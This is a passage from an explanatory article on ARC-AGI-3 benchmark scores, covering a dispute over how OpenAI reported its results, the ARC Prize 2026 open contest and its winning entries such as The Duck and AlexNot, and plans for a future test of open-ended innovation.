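OpenAI's reporting of its scores added to the dispute. According to TNW, the draft that journalists received before the launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and the published version gave 99.99%. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI had apparently replaced the maximum-effort score with the best score from six settings and then rounded it up. A one-point difference hardly matters at this level, but the choice of harness, which wasn't obvious from OpenAI's headline figure, made a difference of 37 points.

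### The open contest and the next benchmark

Commercial scores don't count toward the prizes in ARC Prize's 2026 contest, which offers $2 million for openly published work. The contest has separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and papers. Submissions closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize is due to announce the results on 4 December. Under the rules, the ARC-AGI-3 grand prize carries over to the next year if nobody wins it.

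The winners of the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone, which ended on 30 June, all used small models that they could run locally. ARC Prize gave first place to The Duck, by Tufa Labs, which plays by having Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion weights, write Python in a live session. Like ARC Prize's July harness, The Duck deletes the oldest messages when the conversation gets too long. This may affect The Duck less because it can store information about the game in Python variables, outside the conversation.

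Tufa Labs found that its hand-written tools made the model play worse, and attributed its gains to better models and to showing the model pictures of the board. The third-placed entrant, Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, built extra components for proposing and judging moves, but his best run had them all switched off. He also found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones, as the designers had intended.

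On the ARC-AGI-2 track, Nicky Case and Nora Danger took nearly the opposite approach. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes their program AlexNot, which contains no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the demonstrations, and it solved 13.3% of the public evaluation tasks using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combined with NVARC's winning system from 2025, it scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, up from NVARC's winning score of 24%. The combined score is far below those of the commercial models, but AlexNot's reasoning is entirely readable, and Case and Danger can list what they built into it.

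ARC Prize had apparently published no ARC-AGI-3 scores for Google's Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 by November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares Fable 5.2 with Astra and Gemini 4 on coding, office work and science, but doesn't mention ARC-AGI-3. Because Astra scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter test, a rival has little to gain from taking it, though the top score with the Standard harness could still rise by 37 points.

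ARC Prize hasn't announced a fourth version, but it says it is looking at how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improvements to make more. Case and Danger already refer to a test of open-ended innovation as ARC-AGI-4. Such a test would be harder to score than the first three because somebody would have to judge whether an invention is any good, rather than check whether a grid is right or a game is won.
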